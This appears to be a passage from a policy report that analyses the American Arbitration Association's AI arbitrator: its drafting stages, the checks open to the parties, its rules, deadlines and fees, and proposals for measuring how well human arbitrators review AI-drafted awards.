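The objection is strong against a justification based on general assurances, but weaker against one based on test results. An independent body could choose the planted errors and set the pass mark in advance, making it harder for the court to explain away a poor result. But a court could still test the tool with volunteers who had half an hour per file and then give its own staff four minutes. Approval would therefore have to lapse if the time per file fell below the tested level, or if the supplier replaced the model.

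A ban is also hard to enforce, because a judge can paste a file into a public chatbot without her court adopting the tool or even knowing she used it. Neither a ban nor Green's procedure would catch her unless someone checked how judges work. For open standards such as reasonableness, a test can measure how far AI drafts shift decisions, but it can't determine how much of a shift is acceptable.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

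The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations. It opened its AI arbitrator, mentioned earlier as an example of consent, to construction disputes in November 2025 and has since extended it to commercial cases. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, a case goes through these stages:

1. Both sides submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and each side confirms or corrects the summary.
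2. The AI writes an overview of the whole case, including a timeline and the main issues, and both sides can comment on it.
3. The AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit them.
4. The AI analyses these issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts the award. The arbitrator reviews it, makes any changes and signs it.

The parties' checks are the best feature of this design. The launch statement, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), calls them the "first level of human oversight". A contractor who finds that the summary ignores an invoice can say so before anyone decides the case, and the arbitrator also sees the comment. This addresses the omissions a reviewer is least likely to notice.

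Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), emphasises another benefit in the association's podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. She points to research in which people accepted unfavourable outcomes more readily if they felt understood. She thinks courts have too many cases to ask each party whether the court has grasped its argument. But a party who has confirmed an accurate summary may also trust an award whose legal analysis nobody examined closely.

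The parties cannot check that analysis because they never see it or the draft award, only the final one. Once the award is final, the arbitrator may correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors but may not reconsider the claims. If the AI interpreted the invoice correctly but misapplied the contract to it, only the arbitrator can notice the mistake before the award becomes final.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the human arbitrator can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of the draft. The arbitrator must be impartial and independent, and a party can object to the appointment. However, the AI selects the arbitrator from the association's roster, and the rules do not specify the criteria. If the selection favoured arbitrators who finish quickly, it would also tend to favour those who change little.

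The rules do not require the arbitrator to record a provisional view before seeing the AI's. Both parties consent to let the AI make "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. This wording is hard to reconcile with the AAA's assurance on its website that the AI does not make case decisions on its own and acts mainly as an analytical and summarising tool. In this report's terms, the arbitrator assists or corrects a decision that the AI has already proposed.

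According to a May 2026 article in the National Law Review, the arbitrator reviews the summaries with the parties' comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis before the AI writes it. An arbitrator who adds a missing issue at that point can change the whole award. But the arbitrator is only editing the list of issues at this stage, and the AI is still the first to propose how to decide each one.

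The rules do not require the arbitrator to read the original submissions or explain why he agrees with the draft either. The award contains brief reasons, but the AI drafts them. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" and mentions special training in reviewing AI-generated analyses. In June 2026, the association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* added that a good arbitrator considers the record and evaluates competing arguments. These statements describe what the reviewer should achieve, but there would be much the same evidence of the review whether or not the arbitrator did it conscientiously.

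The arbitrator has five business days after the parties have commented on the AI's overview to edit the issues, comment on the analysis, review the draft and issue the award. The AAA extends this deadline only in exceptional circumstances. The timetable allows up to 40 business days before then for the response to the claim and the three rounds of submissions, so another day or two for reading would hardly slow the case down.

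The fee may limit the arbitrator's reading more than the schedule does. A claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's administrative costs and the arbitrator's pay. If $1,500 of that went to an arbitrator who charged $300 an hour, it would cover five hours of work. That may be plenty for a dispute over a few invoices but far too little for a 2,000-page file. Frank Rossi, the AAA's chief operating officer, said on the podcast that the organisation wants to reduce "human touch points" as much as possible for efficiency. He was talking about user support, not the arbitrator's review, but the same incentive applies to both.

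The AAA advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. It published similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing in construction disputes. It gives no figures in its rules or on its page for users for how often arbitrators change the drafts or how many errors they miss. A customer can therefore compare the price with that of ordinary arbitration, but not the quality of the review.

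Omer Er, a New York lawyer quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator For Construction Arbitrations* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), argues that the human must be an active editor who checks for bias, not a "passive endorser". He warns that a losing party might challenge an award by claiming that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. That claim would be hard to prove. After a Canadian decision set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone could detect over-reliance without obvious signs such as invented cases. The AAA's rules also bar the parties from calling the arbitrator to testify in related court proceedings, so they could not ask the arbitrator there how he reviewed the draft.

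The AAA could produce better evidence without changing the process much. It could have arbitrators record their view of each key issue before they see the AI's analysis, and publish how often the final award differs from the draft. It could also test its arbitrators on some of its thousands of closed construction cases, with the parties' names removed and errors planted in the drafts, to measure how many mistakes they catch in the time the fee pays for.
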